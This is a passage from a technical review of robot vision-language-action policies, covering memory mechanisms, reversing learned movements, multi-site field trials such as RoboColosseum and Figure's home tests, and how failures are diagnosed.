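The student thinks committing to a plan stopped the policy from constantly reversing its decisions. But averaging plans may also have caused part of the problem. If one plan goes through the doorway and another reaches for the handle, their average does neither. The team changed the commitment and the averaging at the same time, so the result can't separate their effects. A longer commitment also doesn't give the policy a memory. After two seconds it starts again from the current view, and a trip to the garage takes much longer than that.

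The same robot also went back in a small way. After a failed grasp, it moved away, changed its angle and tried again, and it did something similar after hitting a door frame. According to the student, no demonstration contained these retries. The training data covered 22 tasks, though, and the robot presumably backed away from things in many of them for other reasons, so the movement itself may have been familiar.

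Another problem was that the team's model learned a shortcut. It learned to continue whatever motion the robot's joint readings indicated, but not to start one. As a result, it predicted the recorded actions very accurately during training, but in use the robot mostly jittered in place.

Training favours this because repeating the last command is rarely wrong in a recording. If an arm waits for five seconds and then moves steadily for five, with 50 commands a second, a rule that repeats the last command is wrong only once in 500 commands, when the arm starts to move. In use, however, an arm that followed this rule and began at rest would never move. To fix this, the team hid the joint readings in a share of the training examples, starting at 60% and then decreasing, so that the model had to rely on the images.

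### Why past images can make a policy worse

Giving the policy its past images to make up for missing memory can bring the shortcut back, because two successive images reveal the last movement even when the joint readings are hidden. In the demonstrations, the past action predicts the next one but does not cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in 2019 as causal confusion, and other researchers call it the copycat problem.

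Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-Context Robot Imitation Learning by Focusing on Key History Frames* that a more basic cause is that training data covers too few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. If a robot tries 20 grasps and each can succeed or slip, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. A few hundred demonstrations cover almost none of them, and skilled demonstrators seldom slip. After the robot's first slip, the current image may still be familiar to the policy, but if the policy also receives the past, its input as a whole is unlike any in its training.

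They tested this with non-VLA policies that used action chunks in the same way. In one simulated task, the robot had to enter the code 1112134 on buttons whose positions changed every time, so it needed to track how many it had already pressed. The researchers added an objective that trained the image-processing part of the network to predict this number. Its predictions became more accurate on new recordings of demonstrators. On the robot's own attempts, however, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Since the added objective directly rewarded tracking progress, the main problem cannot have been that the original training didn't reward it enough.

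On four real tasks, giving policies past images did not help on average. Policies that saw only the current image succeeded in 14.4% of attempts, and policies that also saw past images sampled at regular intervals succeeded in 12.8%. Without past images, the robot repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer, or pressed the "finished" button after one handful of marshmallows instead of two. With past images, it sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper or went back for marshmallows it was already holding, because it was replaying the order of events in the demonstrations regardless of what had happened.

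The best evidence for the coverage explanation comes from a task in which the robot swaps mugs at a coffee machine. As the researchers added demonstrations, the policy with plain history first got worse, then improved until it matched their own method, though it needed far more data to do so. Longer action chunks also helped. In the button task, with chunks of 10 actions, the error in estimating the number of presses was 7.2 times as large in the robot's own attempts as in the demonstrations. With chunks of 50, it was only 2.9 times as large.

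### Keeping a few images or writing notes

If there are too many possible histories for training to cover, one solution is to discard most of each one. Mark and colleagues keep only keyframes, images from moments that matter to the task. Once a second, a VLM answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl, and the system stores an image when the answer changes to yes. An attempt with three slips then leaves images of the same few moments as an attempt with none, so the policy's input during use resembles its training data.

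This raised the average success rate on the four real tasks to 53.6%. The best earlier method, which trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its next ones, reached 31.8%. Searching six drawers for a key remained hard, with a 33% success rate, partly because the robot dropped the key inside drawers and no demonstration showed how to recover from that. The VLM also made mistakes, such as mistaking an empty-handed drop for one with an object in hand, which made the robot press the button too early.

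In *MemER*, Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLM to choose up to eight keyframes and issue short commands, which a fine-tuned π0.5 carries out. In one task, the robot takes objects off two shelves, dusts the shelves and puts the objects back where they were. It returned 38 of 40 objects to the right place, compared with 24 when the VLM received the last 16 seconds of images and 12 when the VLM received only the current image.

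In *HeLM*, Kim and colleagues store the robot's memory as text. A VLM watches for events from a fixed list and updates a written note, for instance that the robot has pressed the red button twice. It then chooses the next command for π0. Across five real-world tasks, the robot completed every step in the right order and stopped at the right time in 81.3% of attempts. The same system succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when it used keyframes instead of notes, and π0 alone succeeded in none.

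Kim and colleagues also tested memory across instructions. The robot carried out one instruction, returned to its starting pose and then received another that depended on the first. This is closer to the bedside situation, where the request to go back comes after the first errand is over. When the robot had to put an object back in its original position, it completed 97.7% of the steps with notes and 22.2% with keyframes. They point out that benchmarks such as LIBERO-Mem and RoboMME, a 2026 benchmark for memory in general robot policies, mainly test memory within a single task.

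These two studies disagree about whether images or text work better as memory. When Sridhar and colleagues replaced the images in their system with text, the robot returned only 17 of 40 objects to the right place. The studies probably disagree because their notes contained different information. Sridhar and colleagues' notes listed the commands that the VLM had already given, such as "look in left bin", but not what the robot saw there, while the notes in *HeLM* record the events themselves. The keyframe version of *HeLM* often failed to stop once images had accumulated. Each team therefore compared a good version of its own method with a weak version of the other.

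Osterberg and colleagues combined text and images in a single model. A small classifier inside π0.5 detects events such as "grabbed box", adds each one to the written instruction and stores an image from that moment. The scores below are percentages from 25 simulated attempts at each task. The row for three lifts shows the share of steps completed, and the row for the original location shows placement accuracy.

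| Task | No memory | Notes | Keyframes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a box and put it down | 52 | 96 | 92 | 100 |
| The same, three times | 22 | 93 | 23 | 96 |
| Return the box to its original location | 6 | 30 | 52 | 79 |
| Tap the plate that held the box, out of four | 8 | 20 | 96 | 96 |

Notes are good for counting, and keyframes are good for remembering places. A list of events can grow with every repetition, while this model stored only a few images and lost the early ones. Images can also support counting if the model can store enough of them. With up to eight keyframes, the robot in *MemER* was off by a single scoop in 20 trials. The note "grabbed box" doesn't include a location, so with notes alone the robot chose among the four plates at about chance.

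In the same experiments, adding notes helped more than choosing better images. Over all five simulated tasks, a version of π0.5 with one image from every six seconds averaged 68.2%. With keyframes at detected events, the average was 72.6%, and with both keyframes and notes it was 93.4%. Physical Intelligence's MEM (2026) also combines images and text, with recent images for the short term and written summaries for the long term.

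### Getting the memory to the movements

A memory helps only if it reaches the part of the system that moves the robot. In *MemER* and *HeLM*, the VLM has the memory, and the policy that controls the arm receives only the current view and a short command. Osterberg and colleagues tested this arrangement on a real arm that had to remove a bottle from a 60 by 80 centimetre table and wipe the spot where it had stood. *MemER* succeeded in 13% of attempts, even though the researchers had added location words such as "left" and "center" to its commands. The researchers' own model, which gives the stored images directly to the network that controls the arm, succeeded in 80%.

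Both systems succeeded in 87% of attempts with the tape measure, where a simple command is enough. On the trip from the bedroom, a short command such as "second door on the left" would also be enough to identify a door, but it would not tell the robot exactly where on the counter the glass had stood.

Two-part systems can also fail when a correction comes too late. In a bean-scooping task, the VLM in *MemER* sometimes issued the command to put the spoon away after two scoops instead of three. By the time it issued the correct command, the arm was in a position from which the lower policy did not follow it. A wrong memory entry can also do lasting harm. Mistakes in detecting events accounted for 64% of the failures in *HeLM*, which cannot correct a note after writing it.

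*ActMem* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the VLM a timestamped video of the robot's past, from which it works out the current step of the task. The action expert then receives the internal signals that the VLM computed while doing so, rather than only a command, along with detailed features of the current view. One task is to pull a set number of tissues from a box, where no single image shows how many the robot has already pulled. Over four real tasks with 40 attempts each, the model succeeded in 68.8% of attempts, ten percentage points more than the best of three earlier memory systems.

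These percentages can't be used to rank the designs, because each team chose its own tasks and trained the rival systems itself. All the designs also depend on human preparation. Kim and colleagues and Osterberg and colleagues define the possible events in advance, Mark and colleagues write a question for each task, and Sridhar and colleagues set a rule for which image to keep from each step. Dong and colleagues don't need a list of events, but people have to label the steps in their demonstrations.

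This means someone must have anticipated the water robot's return trip. If the list of events includes "picked up glass" and "handed over glass" but not "passed through a doorway", the memory will record the errand accurately but not the route. People would then discover the gap only when they asked the robot to go back, which would be too late to record the route.

### A familiar movement in the opposite direction

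Robots sometimes fail to reverse an action even when the current view shows everything they need. For example, a robot told to close an open cabinet can see that it is open, so it doesn't need to remember anything. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, fine-tuned a robot model on 25 demonstrations of opening a cabinet and then asked it to close one. It failed in all ten attempts, replaying the opening movement instead. It did much the same when asked to put a bottle in a box, and succeeded only once in ten attempts.

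The base model was a world-action model rather than a standard VLA. It builds on a video generator and predicts future images along with movements. We would still expect this failure from underdetermination. Every fine-tuning example had the same instruction, so the model could fit the data perfectly without using the words. The fine-tuning data contained neither the closing movement nor a link between the word "close" and that movement.

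Park and colleagues' remedy supplies the missing movement while the robot is working. They recorded ten demonstrations of each new task with a human hand and put them in a searchable pool. At every step, the system finds the recorded moment that best matches the present one, using the instruction, the camera image, the positions of the objects and the pose of the arm. The model then computes

a = a_pool + Δa

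where a_pool is the hand's next movement in the recording and Δa is a correction for the difference between a hand and a gripper. The model had learned to make such corrections from paired recordings of opening the cabinet, and its parameters did not change afterwards.

With the pool of new demonstrations, the robot closed the cabinet in three of ten attempts, compared with none without it, and put the bottle in the box in eight, compared with one. The cabinet result could be due to chance, but the bottle result is very unlikely to be. In simulation, on five tasks missing from the training data, the model succeeded in 4% of attempts without the pool and 31.5% with it. Replaying the closest recording without a model succeeded in 26%. The new demonstrations therefore provided most of the benefit, and the model did not produce the missing movements on its own. Retrieval also raised π0.5's success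 rate at pushing a block to unfamiliar angles from 6.6% to 25.1%.

### Playing movements backwards

*CycleVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot undo steps by playing its recorded movements in reverse. The researchers trained a VLA to output the robot's movements along with an estimate of its progress through each step of a task. When the estimate reaches 90%, a general VLM predicts from the scene whether the step is about to fail. If so, the robot returns to the start of an earlier step and tries again. For the new attempt, it computes eight possible chunks and executes the one closest to the rest.

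To backtrack, the robot reverses its recorded changes of position Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δₙ by executing −Δₙ, …, −Δ₂, −Δ₁, which returns the hand to where it began. The policy does not compute these movements, so it needs no demonstrations of going backwards. The system scored 95.3% on LIBERO. It also raised the success rate of partly trained models to roughly that of models trained for 150,000 more steps. Because these were familiar tasks, the results show that backtracking helps with slips, but not whether it helps in unfamiliar scenes.

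Reverse playback restores the robot's position but not the state of the world. If the gripper has dropped a cup, running the arm backwards leaves the cup on the floor. Ma and colleagues therefore have the VLM choose how far to go back, for example to the step where the robot picks up the cup.

Small errors also matter more over a longer distance. An arm bolted to a table can measure its joints precisely, but wheels slip. If the water robot's heading is off by two degrees when it starts to reverse down a six-metre hallway, it will be about 21 centimetres off to one side at the far end, enough to hit a door frame. A robot that plays back its movements without a camera also won't respond to a person who has since stepped into the hallway.

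Developers can instead reverse whole demonstrations before training, so that the policy learns the backward movement and can still use the camera to correct it. A recording of a robot placing a cup on a shelf, played backwards, is a plausible demonstration of taking the cup down. Reversal does not work for pouring water, because no movement of the jug brings the water back. The reversed video of the trip down the hallway would show the robot driving backwards while facing the bedroom, so it would still lack the view that the robot has after turning round.

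### Learning how to undo a task

When undoing a task takes more than reversing the same movement, a robot can try to learn how the task and its reverse are related. In *Task Parameter Extrapolation via Learning Inverse Tasks from Forward Demonstrations*, Bahar, Dogangun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on matched pairs of demonstrations, in which a robot puts a glass in a dish rack and takes the same glass out and sets it upright on the table. They then tested whether the network could take out other glasses when it had received only a demonstration of putting each one in.

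The network turns the forward movement into a set of numbers r_F and the inverse movement into r_I, and mixes them in random proportions during training:

r = p · r_F + (1 − p) · r_I

with p between 0 and 1. From this mixture and a picture of the glass, it has to reproduce both movements. Because the proportions vary, r_F and r_I have to carry much the same information. For a new glass, the researchers set p to 1, so that the forward demonstration alone determines r, and read off the inverse movement.

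On a real robot, this worked in 90 of 108 attempts, compared with 7 of 108 for another network trained on the same demonstrations. The success rate was 96% when one of the six glasses lacked inverse demonstrations and 74% when three did, because there were fewer complete pairs to learn from. In another test, the robot learned to push and pull a cube with two tools. After one demonstration of pushing with each of two new tools, it could pull the cube with either in seven of ten attempts.

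The network depended on correctly paired forward and inverse demonstrations. In a simulated version with several types of object, it succeeded on average in 10, 8.1 and 8.2 of 10 attempts at poking, pushing and picking up new objects in the inverse direction. When Bahar and colleagues paired the demonstrations at random, the averages fell to 0, 0 and 3.5. The data contained the same movements in both cases, but only the correct pairs showed which movement undoes which. This is direct evidence that a robot can be trained on both directions and still not learn how they are linked.

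The method covers only a narrow range of tasks, and its network had about a million parameters and took no written instructions. The method assumes that the inverse movement for a new object resembles one the robot has already learned for another object. If undoing a task requires an extra step, such as releasing a catch that closed by itself, the forward demonstration doesn't show that step. No one has yet shown that a large VLA learns how forward and inverse movements are related from ordinary household data, where matched pairs of the two are probably rare.

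### A map instead of a recording

A robot with a map does not have to learn the trip back to the kitchen separately from the trip out. HomeBody, in which a general VLM chooses among ready-made skills, maps a room while exploring it, and its navigation skill takes a target as input. If it had explored the hallway and the rooms on either side, a route planner could compute the way from the bedside to the kitchen as easily as the outward route, so nobody would have to demonstrate the return trip. The VLM would work out that "back" means the kitchen.

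However, a map of the home does not record the route the robot took. If two routes lead to the kitchen, the planner may choose the shorter one instead of the one the robot used. To follow the request literally, the system would also have to log its positions during the outward trip. In the medicine demonstration, HomeBody used its memory to find a drawer, which is a different problem from retracing a path.

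Maps also go out of date as the robot works. Sridhar and colleagues give this as a reason why spatial maps, which are common in navigation, are hard to use for handling objects. After a robot carries a glass from the kitchen counter to the bedroom, a map made that morning still shows the walls correctly but has the glass in the wrong room.

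## Trials in homes and workplaces the models had not seen

The memory experiments isolated one difficulty at a time, but a robot in a real kitchen can face many at once. Field trials measure how often robots cope with such combinations. Both universities and robot companies have run these trials. A company that tests its own model also picks the tasks, counts the successes and decides which failures to publish, so its results should be considered separately.

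### A downloaded policy in a university kitchen

GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes more than 300 trials at the University of Pennsylvania in 2025. The researchers downloaded a version of π0 fine-tuned on DROID, a large open collection of recordings from one type of robot arm, the Franka. They set up a Franka in a kitchen, with one camera on its wrist and another at its side, and did not calibrate the cameras or train the model further. They improvised the tasks, moved objects and cameras around, and looked for cases where the model might fail.

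On average, the robot got 42.3% of the way through a task. In six of the seven types of task, which included pouring, folding and opening drawers, it completed the task in 19% to 29% of attempts. With coffee machines, it averaged only 8% progress. The researchers were still impressed, because until recently nobody could download someone else's policy and expect it to do even simple things on a different robot.

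Changes in appearance often did little harm, as in the simulated tests. The arm grasped a transparent bottle and a toy fish that blended into a colourful board game, and it kept working while people moved around in the background. It had more trouble judging height. When the arm had to put a bottle in a bowl, it didn't lift the bottle high enough and pushed against the bowl. Asking it to raise the bottle by 10 centimetres made no difference.

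Wording mattered far more than it usually does in LIBERO. The arm never succeeded when told to "Close the toilet", which was a toy, but always did when told to "Close the white lid of the toilet". It put a can into "the red tray" in 58% of attempts, but never when the instruction said only "the tray". One likely reason is that the model can't tell the task from the sight of a kitchen counter, just as it can't from the shared scene in LIBERO's Goal suite.

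Some of the errors resemble the familiar behaviour that π0.5 fell back on in LIBERO. When the researchers typed random letters, the arm picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in DROID. When they asked it to fold a newspaper, it always tried to fold from left to right, and it made no progress when they asked for right to left. But it got 80% of the way through folding a T-shirt from right to left, so it had not learned to fold everything from left to right.

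The researchers stress that these checks were informal. They ran no matching trials in the places where the DROID recordings were made, so the results don't show how many of the failures were due to the new kitchen. For example, the arm never managed to pour from a glass teapot, which was new to the model, but the researchers note that the gripper may be unable to hold a teapot firmly.

### Blind comparisons in many places

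Results from one kitchen may not hold in another. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread its evaluations over seven universities, all using the same type of Franka arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes. For each task, they ran two policies in turn, without knowing which was which, and noted which did better. From more than 600 such comparisons, the project ranked seven policies more accurately than a conventional single-site test could.

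Running two policies in the same scene removes most of the differences between sites from the comparison. Success rates from a dim basement and a sunny office aren't comparable, but those of two policies tested in the same basement are. The result is only a ranking, however, so the best of seven policies could still fail at most tasks.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to more robots and also measured success. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs, among them π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and three general models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The robots were a cheap arm called the SO-101, a Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms and a G1 humanoid.

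In the part of the study that the researchers call the Open Track, the operators invented a feasible task from whatever was at hand and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. None of the models received any training on the task. To rank models that had faced different tasks, the researchers assumed that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the ability of the model and β is the difficulty of the task. If they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The operators' ratings give a first estimate of β, and the outcomes then adjust it. If both models fail, the task was probably harder than the operator thought. The published ratings are a rescaled θ, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that one model completes 10% of the time, a model with 400 more points should succeed about 53% of the time.

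No model succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any of the six task categories, which included picking and placing, opening and closing, and using tools. On tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, 30.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress on tasks rated 9 or 10 was 3.5%, so most of these attempts went wrong early.

The difficulty β combines everything that makes a task hard. An unfamiliar object raises it, but so does a slippery one that appears in thousands of training recordings. The ratings can therefore show which model performs best in a new place, but they don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from gaps in training coverage.

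The rankings also depend on where the operators worked, so a trial in one building is weak evidence about which model will do better in another. Nguyen and colleagues split the sites at random into two halves and ranked the models separately on each. For the Franka and YAM arms, about 85% of the pairs of models were in the same order in both halves. For the SO-101, only 59% were, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

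Neither project is fully independent of the companies and teams whose models it might rank. Karl Pertsch, who helped lead RoboArena, also works for Physical Intelligence. Several of the researchers behind RoboColosseum built MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score of the five VLAs in every category. Blind scoring protects against favouritism by the operators, but not against an advantage from the training data. For two of the robots, the VLAs' training recordings came from the MolmoAct2 project.

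### After 100 demonstrations on the spot

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the VLAs under familiar conditions. For each of 20 tasks, they recorded 100 demonstrations at the test site with the same robot and fine-tuned every VLA on them. Each model then attempted each task 25 times, with some variation in where the objects stood. The figures below are success rates in per cent, averaged over each robot's five tasks.

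| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm | 82.4 | 77.6 | 59.2 | 40.0 | 36.8 |
| Franka arm | 42.4 | 84.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 40.8 |
| Two YAM arms | 20.0 | 93.6 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 30.4 |
| G1 humanoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two figures for the YAM arms are low partly because the operators stopped a task for safety and counted the remaining attempts as failures. They stopped GR00T N1.7 on a task with a microwave and LingBot-VLA v2 on one with a drawer.

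π0.5 ranked last among the VLAs on the Franka arm in the Open Track, yet it succeeded in 84% of attempts after fine-tuning. Local demonstrations evidently make a large difference. They can't account for the whole gap, though, because the operators invented the tasks in the Open Track, while the researchers selected the 20 tasks for fine-tuning. Performance before fine-tuning was also a poor guide to performance afterwards. On the Franka arm, only three of the ten pairs of VLAs kept the same order.

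Not every failure can be blamed on novelty. The humanoid failed all 625 attempts even though the demonstrations showed the same robot, task and place as the test. The tasks involved walking, carrying a box, folding a towel and hanging up keys, and the best model averaged 23% progress. A hundred demonstrations may be too few for a body with so many joints.

Models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations also failed at different points. When the Franka arm had to close a laptop, G0.5 began to lower the lid in all 25 attempts but got it halfway down in only one. MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 attempts and fully closed in seven, while π0.5 got it nearly closed every time and fully closed in 17. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, these differences must come from the networks, their pretraining or how each model was trained.

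Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) compared familiar and unfamiliar conditions on the same tasks in a smaller study, *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0, RDT-1B (a VLA for two-armed robots) and the simpler imitation policy ACT on a two-armed robot at a white table under constant light. They first kept to the training conditions, then moved the objects, and finally also replaced them with different objects of the same kind.

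ACT was the most reliable under familiar conditions, and π0 adapted best to the changes. Both had learned each task from the same demonstrations, but π0 had broad pretraining and ACT had none, which probably explains part of the difference. The study lists three recurring failures: grasps that just miss, releases that come too early, and drift from the correct state of the task over long sequences. Compounding error could explain the drift, but so could a policy losing track of what it has already done. The trials took place in a laboratory, so they tested new positions and objects but not new rooms.

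### General models at the controls

HomeBody showed that a general VLM can run a robot by choosing among ready-made skills. Nguyen and colleagues compared such models with VLAs on tasks that neither kind had trained on. In 901 of the comparisons, a general model and a VLA attempted the same task on the same robot. The general model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and 242 were ties.

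The three general models led the VLAs by an average of 5.3 percentage points of progress, but their results differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 was 12.1 points ahead of the VLAs it was compared with and GPT-6 Astra was 11.0 points ahead, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind. In the ratings based on full success, GPT-6 Astra came first on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the SO-101 and the YAM arms.

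On new tasks in new places, the VLAs had no clear advantage over a general model, even though they had trained on recordings from the same type of robot that they controlled in these tests. This suggests that what VLAs learn from robot data is closely tied to the tasks in that data. The general models' broader knowledge of objects and language may have made up for their lack of such training.

Still, the 13% limit applied to the general models too. A model that identifies the requested cup and moves the arm towards it scores some progress, even if it then knocks the cup over. The lead in progress is therefore consistent with Chen, Manchester and Chen's argument that understanding a request does not by itself provide the physical skill to carry it out.

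A general model's success rate also depends on the commands it can use. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several language models control simulated robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot through interfaces ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. With an abstract interface, a separate program controls more of the movement. A command such as "pick up the cup" can succeed only if somebody has already built a skill for grasping cups, whereas with direct motor commands the model has to control the grasp itself. Any comparison between a general model and a VLA therefore also depends on the general model's interface.

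### Thirty rented homes

The largest company trial in unfamiliar homes is Figure's test of Helix 2.5. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) ("For the first time, robots walk 'empty-handed' into 30 unfamiliar homes and get straight to work"), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr). Figure ran the evaluation blind, and its executives said the robot succeeded at least once in every home.

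The three chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure chose them because they combine the difficulties of looking for objects, walking through tight spaces, using both hands and handling rigid objects as well as cloth. Many other studies of new situations use an arm fixed to a table or a wheeled robot with plenty of floor space.

Figure set strict conditions for success. In the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It had to fold the towels completely and put them in a basket. On the bed, the pillows had to be in place and the duvet flat, with its corners in the top third of the bed. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person stepped in even once for safety. It used a new starting arrangement for each trial and did not adjust the model between homes.

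Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding were new by having an AI model search for them in the recordings of the three chores and having people review the results. The check did not cover the pretraining data, a collection of videos of human activity called Index. Figure says that none of the tasks in the test made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. Index had received over 16 million videos when Figure announced it in August 2026, and 1.90% of that would be about 300,000. The true number may be quite different, since Figure filters and rebalances the videos before training.

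Figure also trained a second model without the pretraining on Index, keeping the network, chore recordings, training settings and evaluation the same. This model succeeded in only 9% of trials. Because only the pretraining differed, this is strong evidence that broad data on human behaviour helped the robot in new homes.

The all-or-nothing scoring may make the gap in skill look larger than it is. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys and has the same chance of success with each. A robot that succeeds with 96% of toys would clear the whole room in 56% of trials, while one that succeeds with 84% would clear it in only 9%. The improvement per toy would be modest, though somebody who wants a tidy room will care about the whole task.

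The second model also lacked the web-trained VLM that most VLAs start from. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not whether it is better than starting from a VLM.

Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's movements fell so smoothly as the data increased that the largest run's error could be estimated closely from the smaller runs. However, Lian and colleagues found that a small difference in this kind of error can go with a huge difference in success, so the trend doesn't predict how often a robot will finish the chores.

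爱范儿 gives no breakdown of the 183 failures by chore or cause. Adcock posted about four hours of video showing some of the robot's strengths and limits. In one living room, a robot missed its first grasp at the last object, then approached from another angle and got it, according to 智东西 (Zhidx) in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) ("Figure's new model does housework zero-shot in 30 unfamiliar homes and verifies a human-to-robot scaling law"). The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

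The test left out several kinds of novelty. A Korean summary, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) ("Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did housework in 30 homes it had never seen"), reports that Figure made three policies from the pretrained model, one for each chore. A policy that only folds towels can't confuse folding with another chore, so the trial could not reveal the failures to follow instructions that were so common in LIBERO. The chores also require less memory than an errand with a return trip, because they leave visible signs of progress, such as toys still on the floor. 爱范儿 adds that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego bricks on the carpet, and that buyers won't want to tidy up before the robot starts work.

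It is also unclear how many of the failures happened because the homes were unfamiliar. Figure reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of the older Helix 02, which had trained on data from the one site where it worked. If so, many of the failures in the rented homes may have had little to do with the new surroundings. But the models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What Dream-1 covers

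In October 2026, Dream Labs, a new company, made a broader claim than Figure's. *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces its world-action model, Dream-1, and claims that the model can control robots it has never seen, even when the task and place are also new. An earlier model from the same team needed about 30 minutes of recordings from a new robot before it could use that robot for unfamiliar tasks.

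The company limits the claim to robots with two arms and parallel grippers, which grasp objects between two fingers. The claim does not cover a single arm on a table or a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The company also says only that the model works on "many" two-armed robots with these grippers, and it calls the results early signs.

Dream Labs supports its claim with video clips of tasks such as putting an egg in the empty spot of a carton. The company recorded some, and outside testers at 12 sites recorded others. For 27 simulated robots, the company selected at most five attempts for each. Such clips show that the model can do a task on a given robot, but not how often it succeeds. An operator who invents a task on the spot, as in RoboColosseum, would see the failures too.

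### A sweet potato in an air fryer

Physical Intelligence's air fryer test of π0.7 involved a new task rather than a new home. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the robot failed to load a sweet potato into the appliance when it received only the overall request, but succeeded when a person talked it through the task one step at a time.

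This coaching works because the company trained the model to follow short instructions given along with the overall task. Ai and colleagues divided recordings of long tasks into segments and labelled each with a short instruction, such as "open the fridge door". A person can supply these instructions while the robot works and change them as the task proceeds. Ai and colleagues can then train a second copy of the model on the coaching session, so that it learns to choose the next instruction from the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far. This copy replaces the person, and the robot does the whole task by itself.

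The air fryer, the potato and the policy were the same with and without coaching. The robot made the necessary movements when somebody named each step, so it failed without coaching because it could not work out the right sequence of steps from the overall request. But a live coach also watches the robot and can repeat or rephrase an instruction, so the coaching may have supplied more than the sequence.

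Physical Intelligence regards the success as a sign of compositional generalisation. The company searched its training data and found only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some recordings from DROID. It describes these as quite different from what its robot did in the test.

The Decoder disputes this. The company's video shows one of the DROID recordings, in which a Franka arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. The robot's task was nearly the same, with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. The robot may therefore have reproduced a close training example instead of composing a new behaviour. The same suspicion arises with language models when their test questions turn up in their training text.

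Exact recall is unlikely, because the recording comes from a different robot. The Franka's joint commands would not work unchanged on the test robot, which also had to handle a potato and work in a different kitchen. But the recording does show the hardest part of the idea, that an air fryer has a drawer that opens and that food goes inside. The company concedes that it can hardly be certain which tasks are truly new in such a large and varied collection. It also argues that the distinction makes no practical difference, since compositional generalisation means recombining familiar pieces.

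The company is right as far as a person who wants a potato cooked is concerned, but the distinction matters a great deal for predicting the next failure. A model that composes skills freely should also cope with an appliance that appears in no recording. A model that needs a close example will fail there, and a developer would have to search the training data to know in advance that it will.

The coached success is also weaker evidence for composition than the company suggests, whichever recordings the model drew on, because the coach did much of the composing by choosing the steps and their order. The model still had to carry out each step in an unfamiliar setting, starting from wherever the last one ended. That is more than the models in LIBERO-PRO could do when they had to put a bowl on the stove and then turn the stove on. Once the second copy has trained on the coaching session, the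 task is no longer new to the system.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A field trial may reveal little about why a robot stops in the middle of a task. In the Pennsylvania kitchen, the arm reached for a drawer, took hold of the handle and froze. GRASP Lab offers three explanations for such freezes. The VLM inside π0 is small and may not have interpreted the instruction correctly. In the training data, the arm is usually still when its hand is on a handle, so a policy without memory may predict stillness as the next action. Or the model may have produced a malformed string of action symbols, which the software replaces with no movement.

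All three leave the arm motionless, but they need different remedies. A larger VLM would address the first, while memory or more recordings of the pull would address the second. The third is a software fault unrelated to whether the drawer is new, and a log would identify it because the software reports an error whenever it can't decode an action. For the second, staff at Physical Intelligence suggested choosing among the probable actions with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable one. If the arm then pulls the drawer open, the policy had already learned the right movement.

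Field trials can identify causes better when the experimenter changes one thing and repeats the attempt. In the toilet lid trials, only the instruction changed, and the arm responded to just one of the two, though it was able to close the lid. The Pennsylvania researchers also covered the cameras one at a time. With both cameras uncovered, the arm put a pink object in a bowl in all four attempts. It succeeded in two when the side camera was covered midway, and froze every time when the wrist camera was covered. Four attempts are few, but a difference between none and all four is unlikely to be chance, so the policy clearly depended on the wrist camera for this task.

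Repeating an attempt exactly is harder in a home than in a simulator. The object never lands in the same place twice, daylight changes, and a failed attempt may leave water on the counter. To limit these differences, Nguyen and colleagues ran their two models back to back, and Figure used the same reset conditions for both of its models. This isolates the effect of the model, but no trial measured the effect of the home by repeating the same chore with the same model in a familiar home.

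Even then, some tasks may be beyond the robot's hardware, as the teapot may have been for the Franka's gripper. One check is to have a person steer the robot through the same task. Physical Intelligence did this when π0.7 folded T-shirts on a two-armed robot for which the model had no folding data. According to The Decoder, the model succeeded in 80% of attempts, about the same rate as experienced operators on their first tries with that robot. Without the operators' results, the model's failures would have looked like a gap in its training data.

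## Diagnosis: training data, model internals and warning signs

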